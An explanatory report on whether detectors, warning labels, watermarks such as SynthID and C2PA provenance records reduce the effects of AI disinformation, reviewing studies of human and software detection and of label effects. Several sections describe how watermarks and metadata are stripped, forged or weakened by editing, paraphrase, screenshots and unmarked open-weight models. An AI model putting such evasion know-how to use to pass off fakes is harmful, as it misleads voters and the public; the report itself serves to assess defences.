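# Do detection, labels, watermarks and provenance records reduce the effects of AI disinformation?

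## What it would take to show that a countermeasure works

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread on purpose. It is much older than generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, but generative AI has made convincing fakes cheap and quick to produce. Governments and technology companies have responded largely by trying to identify AI-generated material and tell viewers about it. Whether this reduces the effects of AI disinformation depends both on how well these tools work and on how viewers and voters respond, and researchers know far more about the tools.

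Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous account posts a video in which a candidate appears to admit to taking a bribe. She never said it. Someone made the clip with a video generator and an imitation of her voice.

Four countermeasures might be used. Detection means examining a clip, either by eye or with a detector, which is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator adds to the picture or sound when creating it, and that a matching detector can read later. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file that states who or what made it and how it was edited afterwards; the open standard is C2PA. Labels are notices shown to the viewer. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how the content was made, while a harm label warns that content may mislead or is false, whatever its origin.

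### AI-made and false are different properties

Detection, watermarks, provenance records and process labels all concern where a clip came from and don't settle whether it is true. A correct finding about the origin of the candidate's video helps the viewer because the video is both AI-made and false, but clips are often one without the other.

In May 2024, a video circulated in right-wing spaces online in which Rachael Maskell, a British Labour MP, told a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. Her words and mouth did not seem to match, and the BBC logo appeared to move, but the footage was genuine, according to the technology news site Verdict. A perfect detector would therefore have cleared the video, even though it came from a 2015 rally in York and people were passing it off as recent.

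*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in WIRED's collection of AI uses in the 2024 elections. According to the summary that Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Schneier also remarks, in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, that AI did not drive two of the major false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, about pet-eating and federal hurricane relief. A process label on every AI-made item would have marked a good deal of innocent campaign material and left both of those stories unlabeled.

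### What the international assessments found

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is the first full edition of a review of the science on AI risks that governments backed after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It drew on 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In section 2.1.2, on manipulating public opinion, the report finds that people often cannot tell AI text from human text and tend to overestimate their ability to do so. It describes techniques for identifying AI content as "helpful but often easy to circumvent". Section 2.1.1, on harm to individuals, explains that capable adversaries can remove a watermark and others can trick the detector that reads it. That section also calls the efficacy of warning labels mixed, citing an experiment in which warnings raised the rate at which people spotted a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person)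 from 10.7% to 21.6%.

Figure 2.1 in the same edition bears most directly on whether countermeasures work. It sets out the stages between someone's intention to manipulate the public and an effect on society. Evidence is strong at the early stage, on whether AI can produce the content, and sparse at the later ones. Bengio attributes the sparse evidence to gaps in research and warns against reading it as proof that such campaigns fail. A systematic review of 99 studies of fake news found only eight that had tried to measure direct impacts, and those eight generally found that exposure was limited and concentrated in particular groups. A label or watermark may therefore have little harm to prevent, and nobody can tell whether it prevented any unless the harm is measured.

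Later editions added more evidence on the early stages. In November 2025, the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported sturdier watermarks, better cryptographic provenance methods, improved standard file formats and continued work on detectors. It also reported that companies apply these tools inconsistently, and that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade the signals, so defences lag behind attackers who adapt. One study it cites found that AI companies had kept their voluntary promises on provenance measures such as watermarking better than their other promises, but this is evidence about adoption and does not yet show any effect on viewers.

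The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has much more on persuasion in the laboratory. In one experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people. Bengio and colleagues still found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or more effective there than human manipulation. Around 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is identified as AI-generated. This figure comes originally from Meta's account of its own platforms during the 2024 elections and can include only the AI content that Meta recognised, so it is better read as a minimum. Bengio and colleagues concluded that labelling content as AI-generated "has not proven effective at reducing manipulation", and that society's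 wider defences, including media literacy and real-time detection, remain largely untested.

### Whether production or distribution is the bottleneck

These findings reflect a disagreement about what limits propagandists. If their main difficulty is producing convincing material, AI removes it, and marking AI output addresses the right problem. But cheaper production changes little if the main difficulty is getting material in front of people. Bengio reported no consensus in 2025, but noted research suggesting that "cheapfakes", crude manipulations that need no AI, may do as much harm as deepfakes. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that distribution often costs more than generation.

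The best-known American case of 2024 fits the distribution view fairly well. A magician in New Orleans imitated President Biden's voice for an automated phone call that discouraged people from voting. He said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the call reached up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire because a political consultant commissioned it and sent it out. Voters received it by phone, where no label would have appeared.

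*Generative Propaganda* (2025) takes a third position. It argues that social context largely decides whether content resonates and spreads, and it rejects quality, cost and distribution alike as the defining constraint. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious because concealing it carries legal and reputational risks. In those cases, a process label tells the audience nothing new. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly advise looking at the demand for misinformation before the supply. Process labels could still reduce reach, but only indirectly, if viewers decline to share the item or platforms show it to fewer people.

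### The chain from identification to harm

For any of the measures to reduce the damage from the candidate's video, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone or something identifies the clip as AI-made.
2. The signal reaches the viewer, for instance as a label that the platform displays.
3. The viewer notices the signal and believes it.
4. The viewer's belief or behaviour changes as a result.
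5. Harm falls: fewer people are misled, or the election suffers less distortion.

Losses compound at each step from detecting a clip to changing a viewer's mind. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a platform identifies 80% of AI-made clips and labels half of those. Coverage, the share of AI-made clips that reach viewers with a label, is then 40%. If half of the viewers who are shown a label notice and believe it, it registers in 20% of viewings. If it changes the minds of a quarter of those viewers, the measure makes a difference in 5% of viewings, although the detector's vendor can accurately report a detection rate of 80%. Even 5% is probably too high for hostile material, because someone who wants to deceive will choose a generator without a watermark or remove the watermark before posting.

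Studies rarely follow an item down the whole chain. They pick an outcome somewhere along it, and the outcomes are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | What it means for the candidate's video | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived authenticity | The viewer judges whether the recording is genuine | Whether the viewer still thinks she took a bribe |
| Belief in the claim | The viewer judges whether she took a bribe | Whether the viewer's opinion of her changes |
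| Attitude | The viewer likes or trusts her more or less | Whether the viewer acts on it |
| Intention to share | The viewer says whether they would pass the clip on | Whether they do so in a real feed |
| Actual sharing | The viewer passes it on, or does not | Whether the recipients believe it |
| Votes and other real-world results | Turnout or the count changes | Whether the clip caused the change |

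The 2026 assessment shows why these distinctions are needed. Bengio and colleagues found that warnings modestly improve people's ability to spot AI-made video, but that labelling has not proven effective against manipulation. Both findings can be true because a warning or label can change whether people think a video is authentic without changing their beliefs or behaviour.

People's willingness to share a claim is also only weakly related to whether they believe it. *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024), the source of a finding in the 2025 edition, reports an experiment in which 988 Americans read twenty false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. Participants were not told that the statements were false or that a machine had written any of them.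 They rated the accuracy of each on a scale from 0 to 4 and answered whether they would share it on social media. The AI-written statements scored 19.67% lower for accuracy on average, but participants were willing to share 11.94% of them, compared with 11.59% of the human-written ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.69). The correlation between the two answers was only 0.162, so accuracy ratings account for less than 3% of the variation in willingness to share. A measure that lowers belief in a clip could therefore have little effect on how widely it is shared.

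The experiment supports weaker conclusions than readers have drawn from it. Bengio takes the similar sharing rates to show that fabricated content of either kind can easily go viral, but participants only said whether they would share it, and nothing circulated. The accuracy gap may also reflect how the statements were sourced. Most of the human-made ones came from fact-checking sites or an earlier study of fake news, so they had presumably caught on with some people, whereas GPT-4 was simply asked to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19. The finding that nearly 99% of participants failed to identify AI-generated fake news at least once is about what the average error rate would produce. Participants were not asked whether AI had written the statements. They "failed" when they rated a false statement as accurate, which happened with 36.3% of the AI-made ones. Someone who errs at that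 rate on ten independent statements has a 98.9% chance (1 − 0.637¹⁰) of erring at least once.

Correcting a false belief does not reliably change attitudes or votes. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of AI's part in the 2024 elections, cites numerous studies in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs but barely changed feelings towards a candidate or voting intentions. A viewer may accept that the bribe video is fake and still dislike the candidate as much as before. Simon and Altay also doubt that persuasion changes many votes at all. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero, and a study in which some 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal impact. Advertising is an imperfect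 stand-in for a forged confession released two days before the polls, which gives voters what looks like a new fact and leaves the candidate little time to answer. Still, if the clip has only a small effect on votes, a label on it has an even smaller one, which only a huge study could detect.

Election results are little help in judging whether a countermeasure works. Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, but that finding covers only effects large enough to detect. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of AI-made political content that researchers built partly to cover lesser races, where some had expected AI to matter more than in national contests. Habits have also changed since 2024. By August 2026, millions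 of people were using chatbots both to look up election information and to create it, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

### The liar's dividend

Some of the harm occurs without anyone believing a fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. In a reversed version of the running case, the candidate did take the bribe, a bystander filmed her admitting it, and she calls the footage a deepfake. In 2024 a claim went viral that photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally must be fake because her plane showed no reflection of the people. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the crowd was real and the plane stood at an angle. Such accusations may be common. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of Twitter posts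 about the war in Ukraine, in which the most frequent deepfake-related misinformation was calling real media deepfakes.

Countermeasures can reduce this harm or make it worse. A provenance record on the bystander's footage would make the denial harder to sustain, but a detector that wrongly flagged the footage would give the candidate a technical-looking excuse. An experiment that shows people only fakes can't detect either effect, so a fair test must also include genuine clips and measure how much people still believe them.

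A test of a countermeasure also needs comparison groups. Ching and colleagues searched for experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found 22 that qualified. The results were inconclusive on whether deepfakes are unusually persuasive, and many of the experiments did not compare the deepfake with the same falsehood in another form, such as text. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the damage comes from the video and how much from the rumour of a bribe, which would persist even if the video were labelled. Most of the studies also measured effects straight after exposure, but two days later a voter may have forgotten the label and still remember the accusation.

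A convincing test of a label on the candidate's video would therefore randomly assign viewers to see it with or without the label, give others the rumour in text, mix in genuine footage, and ask participants some days later about the bribe, the candidate and the vote. Ideally it would run on a real platform, where people scroll past labels and sharing has consequences. Researchers could not ethically run the full version, because they would have to release a forged confession into a live election. Bengio and colleagues note that ethics constrain realistic manipulation research generally.

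## Identifying AI content by eye and by software

If the candidate's video has no watermark or provenance record, a platform or journalist can identify it as AI-generated only by examining its content. People do this poorly on average. Software can do it very well, but mostly on material similar to its training data.

### How often people are right

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best pooled estimate, combining the results of 56 papers. People classified items correctly about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 52% for text and, in the breakdown reproduced in Ceartas' *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)*, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. The margins of error all included 50%, which is why the preprint was titled *As good as chance*.

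Average accuracy across so many kinds of fakes predicts little about any one clip. *Is this real?*, a 2026 paper comparing human and software detection, lists earlier experiments in which accuracy ranged from chance to 65% for still images of faces and from 58% to 89% for video.

Fakes from newer image generators can be easier to spot than those from older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people real photographs of faces mixed with faces from one of five generators. Before any training, people judging one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 (2020), 78% with the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5, and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024). They attribute this to the newer pictures' polished, idealised look, which untrained people notice more easily than small flaws in skin texture. StyleGAN2's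 fakes may also have been harder to spot because its developers had trained it on the collection that supplied the study's real photographs, so its fakes would tend to share their framing and lighting. The study also used the generators' output without retouching it, whereas a propagandist can make fifty pictures and post the best.

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The figure comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 220 speakers. In that study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were of the same person, without being told that some voices might be artificial. The 80% therefore measures how well a clone imitates a particular person,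 which is what matters when a voter gets a call in the president's voice. A separate group of 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Longer clips were easier to judge, but most were short, averaging about five seconds.

The same edition reports that people took GPT-4o's text for human writing 77% of the time, a figure that is easier to misread because it comes from conversations rather than articles or posts. In the experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates chatted for five minutes with an unseen partner and then judged whether it was a person. They judged real people to be human only 71% of the time. The model's result also owed much to its instructions. The same prompt, used in Jones and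 Bergen's 2024 preprint, told the model to play a terse young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a later test in which judges chatted with a person and a model side by side. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona to play and 36% when it had none. They picked GPT-4o, without a persona, 21% of the time.

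All these participants knew they had something to judge and had little else to do. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva made the task more like ordinary browsing. They found that detection fell when fakes were rare, when videos were shown briefly, when picture quality was lower, or when viewers' attention was divided.

### Warnings and misplaced confidence

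*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the often-quoted rise from 10.7% to 21.6%. The researchers recruited 1,093 people in Britain and used a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five genuine clips of him, and a second group watched four genuine clips and the deepfake, with no warning. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion.

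A third group saw the same clips as the second, but first read that at least one of the five was a deepfake. In this group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake. Another 45% picked more than one video, so they wrongly identified at least one genuine clip as fake.

The doubling is weaker evidence for warnings than it appears. The article's main results don't include the 10.7% figure, and the unwarned viewers answered a different question, which didn't ask them to find a deepfake. The 21.6% figure is also a strict measure, because it counts anyone who picked both the deepfake and a genuine clip as having failed. Among viewers who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the right one, about twice what guessing would give. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time will get all five right only 11.6% of the time (0.65⁵). The same arithmetic applies to a 2026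 test by the British consumer organisation Which?, in which 70% of people got at least one video wrong.

In the warned group, viewers who were confident they could spot deepfakes did no better than the rest. In the groups without a warning, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they did so whether or not a deepfake was present, so their knowledge had made them more suspicious but no more accurate. The section on labels covers how warnings affect belief in a video's message.

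### Whether training or practice helps

Training helps most when it covers the specific generator that made the images. Guo and colleagues gave half of their participants a short video and practice questions about the typical flaws of the one generator whose images they would see. The other half took a longer, general course on all five generators. The table shows average accuracy on single images before and after training.

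| Generator | General course | Matched course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general course did not improve accuracy on the GPT-5 pictures and lowered it for Stable Diffusion 3.5, largely because people began to reject real photographs. With three of the five generators, they became significantly worse at recognising real ones. The matched course did not have this drawback, and neither course's gains had faded significantly among the 342 people who came back five months later. A voter watching the bribe video doesn't know which generator made it, so the general course is the realistic one for the public. Matched training would suit moderators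 or fact-checkers who keep seeing output from the same few tools.

Other evidence suggests that efforts to improve people's detection of deepfakes bring modest gains. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled experiments on such efforts for fake faces and found an accuracy of 62.2%. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed attempts across media and found mixed results. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that specific tips on technique improved detection. Efforts with voices seem less promising. In a 2026 experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but not the accuracy of their answers.

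Heavy use of AI tools seems to help people identify AI content in some tasks but not others. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reported that in an early public version of the chat test, people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were more accurate. Their controlled 2024 experiment found no benefit from either knowledge or frequent chatbot use. Articles give a reader more evidence than five minutes of small talk. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five heavy users to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. The result is striking, but it comes from a panel of five selected people reading carefully.

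### How detectors work, and where they fail

Most detectors that don't read watermarks are classifiers. Developers train a program on many items known to be genuine or AI-made, adjusting its internal settings until its scores separate the two groups. The operator then chooses a threshold and treats anything scoring above it as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items, so a buyer can learn very little from a detection rate without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

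Classifiers usually distinguish AI-generated content from real content by statistical traces too faint for people to see. Guo and colleagues mention seams where a generated face meets the original footage, and irregularities in an image's frequencies (the balance between its coarse and fine detail). These traces are specific to each generator because they result from how it builds an image. A new or updated generator may leave traces that the classifier was not trained to detect.

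Platforms compress uploaded files mainly by discarding fine detail, which contains much of the evidence of AI generation. Screenshots and re-recordings also lose this detail. Partly edited files are hard to detect because most of their content is genuine. If someone replaced only four words and the matching lip movements in real footage of a candidate, a detector's score for the whole clip might barely change. A detector can also flag an authentic photograph because a phone's AI tool sharpened it and left traces.

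Detectors can fail completely on recordings unlike their training data. *Warning*, a 2023 experiment on artificial speech, measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. The detectors scored 100% when the test recordings resembled their training data. On unfamiliar recordings they scored about 25%, worse than guessing, because they tended to rate the genuine speech as more artificial. Human listeners scored about 74%, and hearing some examples first raised this only to 76%.

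Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tests detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024, many of them submitted by users of a public detection site. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. A detector with a nearly perfect AUC would be close to guessing after a fall of that size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the result as performance about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes.

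Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on part of the new material did better on the benchmark, but none matched human forensic analysts. Ceartas, which sells content protection, lists commercial systems as 78% accurate for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. Retraining works until the generators change again, and the generators of late 2026 are much more advanced than any represented in a 2024 collection.

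People and software make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites work in which the combination improved accuracy, but also notes that wrong output from the software can mislead people who would otherwise have decided correctly.

### Detectors for text

Detectors can judge text only by its choice of words, because it has no pixels or sound waves to examine. Some early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how improbable each successive word is according to a language model. Language models tend to produce likely words, so text with low perplexity looks machine-made.

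Detectors can also mistake the writing of people with a limited vocabulary for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate dropped to about 12%.

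The finding does not hold for every detector today. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024), at the testing company ETS, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found nearly perfect accuracy with no bias against non-native writers. Their training data included many essays by non-native writers, which the older tools had probably lacked. But a free detector that still relies on perplexity may well be biased against these writers, and a low overall false positive rate can hide a high one for a minority of writers.

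In the most useful recent comparison, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and an open-source one across many genres, lengths and language models. The commercial detectors clearly beat the open-source one. Pangram had false positive and false negative rates near zero, even on passages of under 50 words, and was the only detector to keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Detecting AI text is therefore much more feasible than its reputation from 2023 suggests, at least when a model wrote all of the text. If a person drafted a post and a chatbot polished it, neither "human" nor "AI" is a correct label.

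### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

Even a small false positive rate can make a detector flag more genuine posts than fakes, because genuine posts vastly outnumber fakes. In the table's example, 1% of 1,000,000 posts are AI fakes, and the detector catches 90% of them. The table compares false positive rates of 5% and 0.1%.

| | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged (of 10,000) | 9,000 | 9,000 |
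| Genuine posts flagged (of 990,000) | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 90% |

For any detector, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fakes are. If only 0.1% of posts were fakes, the better detector would flag 900 fakes and 999 genuine posts, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

The same calculation applies when people judge voices without software. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study recognised 60.8% of clones and mistook 32.6% of real voices for AI. If 1% of the voices a person hears online are clones and the person does as well as those listeners, fewer than 2% of the voices they judge to be AI will actually be clones.

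The 5% detector is unsuitable for automatic labels, since 85% of the posts it labeled would be genuine. The 0.1% detector is a plausible choice if posters can appeal, although a platform handling a billion posts would still mislabel about 990,000 genuine ones. Triage for fact-checkers can tolerate more false positives, because a person looks at each item before anything happens to it. Even the 5% detector is somewhat useful there, since it raises the share of fakes among the posts to be checked from 1% to 15%. However, it leaves 58,500 posts to read, so a small team would have to start with the highest scores.

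A newsroom checking one file is in a different position because it already has a reason to doubt the file. If half of the suspicious clips it receives are fake, a flag from the 5% detector is right about 95% of the time, and one from the 0.1% detector is almost always right. Both detectors miss one fake in ten, so a clip that passes still has about a 9% chance of being fake. These figures hold only if the detector performs as well on this file as it did in testing, which is doubtful for a compressed copy from an unknown generator. A journalist with the bribe video would still need to find out who first posted it and try to get the original recording.

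## Marking content at its source and carrying the mark to the viewer

Watermarks and provenance records work even if AI output looks exactly like genuine material, because they don't depend on traces the generator left by accident. But they help viewers of the candidate's video only if the generator's maker added a mark, the mark survived until the clip reached a platform, and the platform read it and showed a label.

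### How SynthID marks text

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the text version. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID leaves the model alone and changes only the picking:

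1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can calculate again.
2. From the seed, it gives every candidate token 30 scores, each of them 0 or 1. Without the key, these look like coin tosses.
3. It draws a pool of candidates according to the model's probabilities, so likely tokens enter many times and unlikely ones seldom. It pairs them at random and keeps the token with the higher first score in each pair, breaking ties by chance.
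4. The survivors meet in new pairs, which the software compares on the second score, and so on for 30 rounds. The model writes the last token left.

"Grey" and "overcast", for instance, fit about equally well after "The weather today was cold and". The seed makes "grey" more likely in some contexts and "overcast" in others, but averaged over all seeds, each word keeps the probability the model gave it. To check that watermarking did not make the writing worse, Google DeepMind sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates at which users gave a thumbs-up differed by 0.01%, well within the range expected by chance.

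The detector needs the key but not the model. It recalculates the 30 scores for each token in a passage and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more, because tokens with high scores were more likely to be chosen.

Short passages give the detector too few scores to average. If a 200-token passage averages 0.52, that average comes from 6,000 scores. If the scores are independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065. The passage is 3.1 standard errors above 0.5, and only about one unmarked passage in a thousand would score that high. A 50-token passage has 1,500 scores and a standard error of 0.0129, so the same average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and about 6% of unmarked passages would reach it.

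The watermark also works only where the model can choose between words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark.

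In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a text watermark called textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in 95% of those twice as long, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Editing reduced detection the most. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

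A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for labelling a whole platform automatically, because genuine posts far outnumber fakes. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, describes a watermark with detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. However, many social media posts are shorter than 150 words, and no method can find much evidence in two sentences.

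### The version for images

Pictures have far more room for a hidden signal. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder, a program that adds the mark to a finished picture, and a matching decoder that reads it. The encoder works on the output of any generator, so other companies can adopt it without changing their models. The changes to the pixels are too slight for people to see.

In Google DeepMind's tests of a variant for outside partners, the decoder recognised 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging edits tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method recognised 83.37% (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). These rates are much better than those for text, but they cover only the kinds of edit tested.

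### What a C2PA record proves

A C2PA record travels with the file as metadata and leaves the picture or sound unchanged. It contains statements about the file's origin and editing, such as the camera model or the AI system that generated it. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash ties the statements to this file because any change to the picture would produce a different code. A digital signature covers both the statements and the hash, and only the holder of a private cryptographic key can produce it.

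When someone opens the file, compatible software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature against the signer's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If anyone has altered the picture or the statements after signing, one of these checks fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, which lets a viewer follow the file's history.

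A valid record proves who signed which statements about which file, but not that the scene is true. A camera that signs its footage will attach a valid record to a staged confession. Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) describes a report that warns how much depends on the honesty of whoever attaches the credentials. The report also warns that creators often need a recognised certificate authority to gain full trusted status, which could sideline marginalised people. The bystander who filmed the candidate's real admission would have a record only if the phone made one.

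Records can also help with some false content made without AI. For example, a dated record on the original footage of Rachael Maskell would have shown that the video was from 2015, if the record had survived copying.

### What survives the trip to a platform

Provenance metadata is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes. Indicator, an online publication that covers digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many platforms rely on. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture or the wording, but it carries less information. Some systems therefore use both, and heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* notes that an identifier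 in the watermark can sometimes help restore an image's lost metadata.

| What happens to the item | C2PA record | Image watermark | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression or resizing | Often lost or invalid | Usually survives, but heavy compression weakens it | Does not apply |
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives in the wording |
| Re-uploading, or copying and pasting | Platforms often strip it | Usually survives | Survives |
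| Paraphrase or translation | Does not apply | Does not apply | Weakened or lost |

People can also attack marks. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks are vulnerable to removal and forgery, and EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have built tools meant to remove SynthID. A forged AI mark on genuine footage could add to the liar's dividend.

### Which companies mark their output, and who can check

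By late 2026, the largest Western AI companies had adopted some form of marking. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, which other companies use to access its models. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. By then, Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*.

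Text watermarks came later. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID's text watermark worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support it, including several from before the announcement. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and it is switching the watermark on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union. API customers anywhere can turn it on, but a propagandist using ChatGPT outside the EU will get unmarked text without any effort.

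Anyone can now check images, video and audio for SynthID on the SynthID Detector, a public website Google launched in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. It does not cover ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning service in Barrington and colleagues' study, which has announced that it will adopt SynthID. Google bars automated bulk checking, so the site is more useful to a journalist with one suspicious clip than to a platform with millions. Ordinary readers still can't check text, because OpenAI and Anthropic give access to their text detectors only to organisations they approve.

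### Why a clean result proves nothing

If the SynthID Detector finds no mark in the bribe video, the clip may be genuine, but it may also come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have removed the mark. For the same reasons, OpenAI's checking tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

The fewer fakes that carry a mark a detector can read, the less useful it is to know that a clip has no readable mark. Suppose half of the suspicious clips a newsroom receives are fake and 30% of the fakes carry a readable mark. If the detector finds no mark in a clip, the chance that the clip is fake falls from 50% to 41%. If people who want to deceive avoid AI tools that mark their output, so that only 5% of the fakes carry a readable mark, the chance falls only to 49%.

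Marks are easy to avoid. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and choose whether to add a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues concede that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. Commercial tools have also omitted marks. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, the version for software developers added neither the visible logo nor a C2PA record. Marks therefore mostly identify material from people who had no reason to hide its origin.

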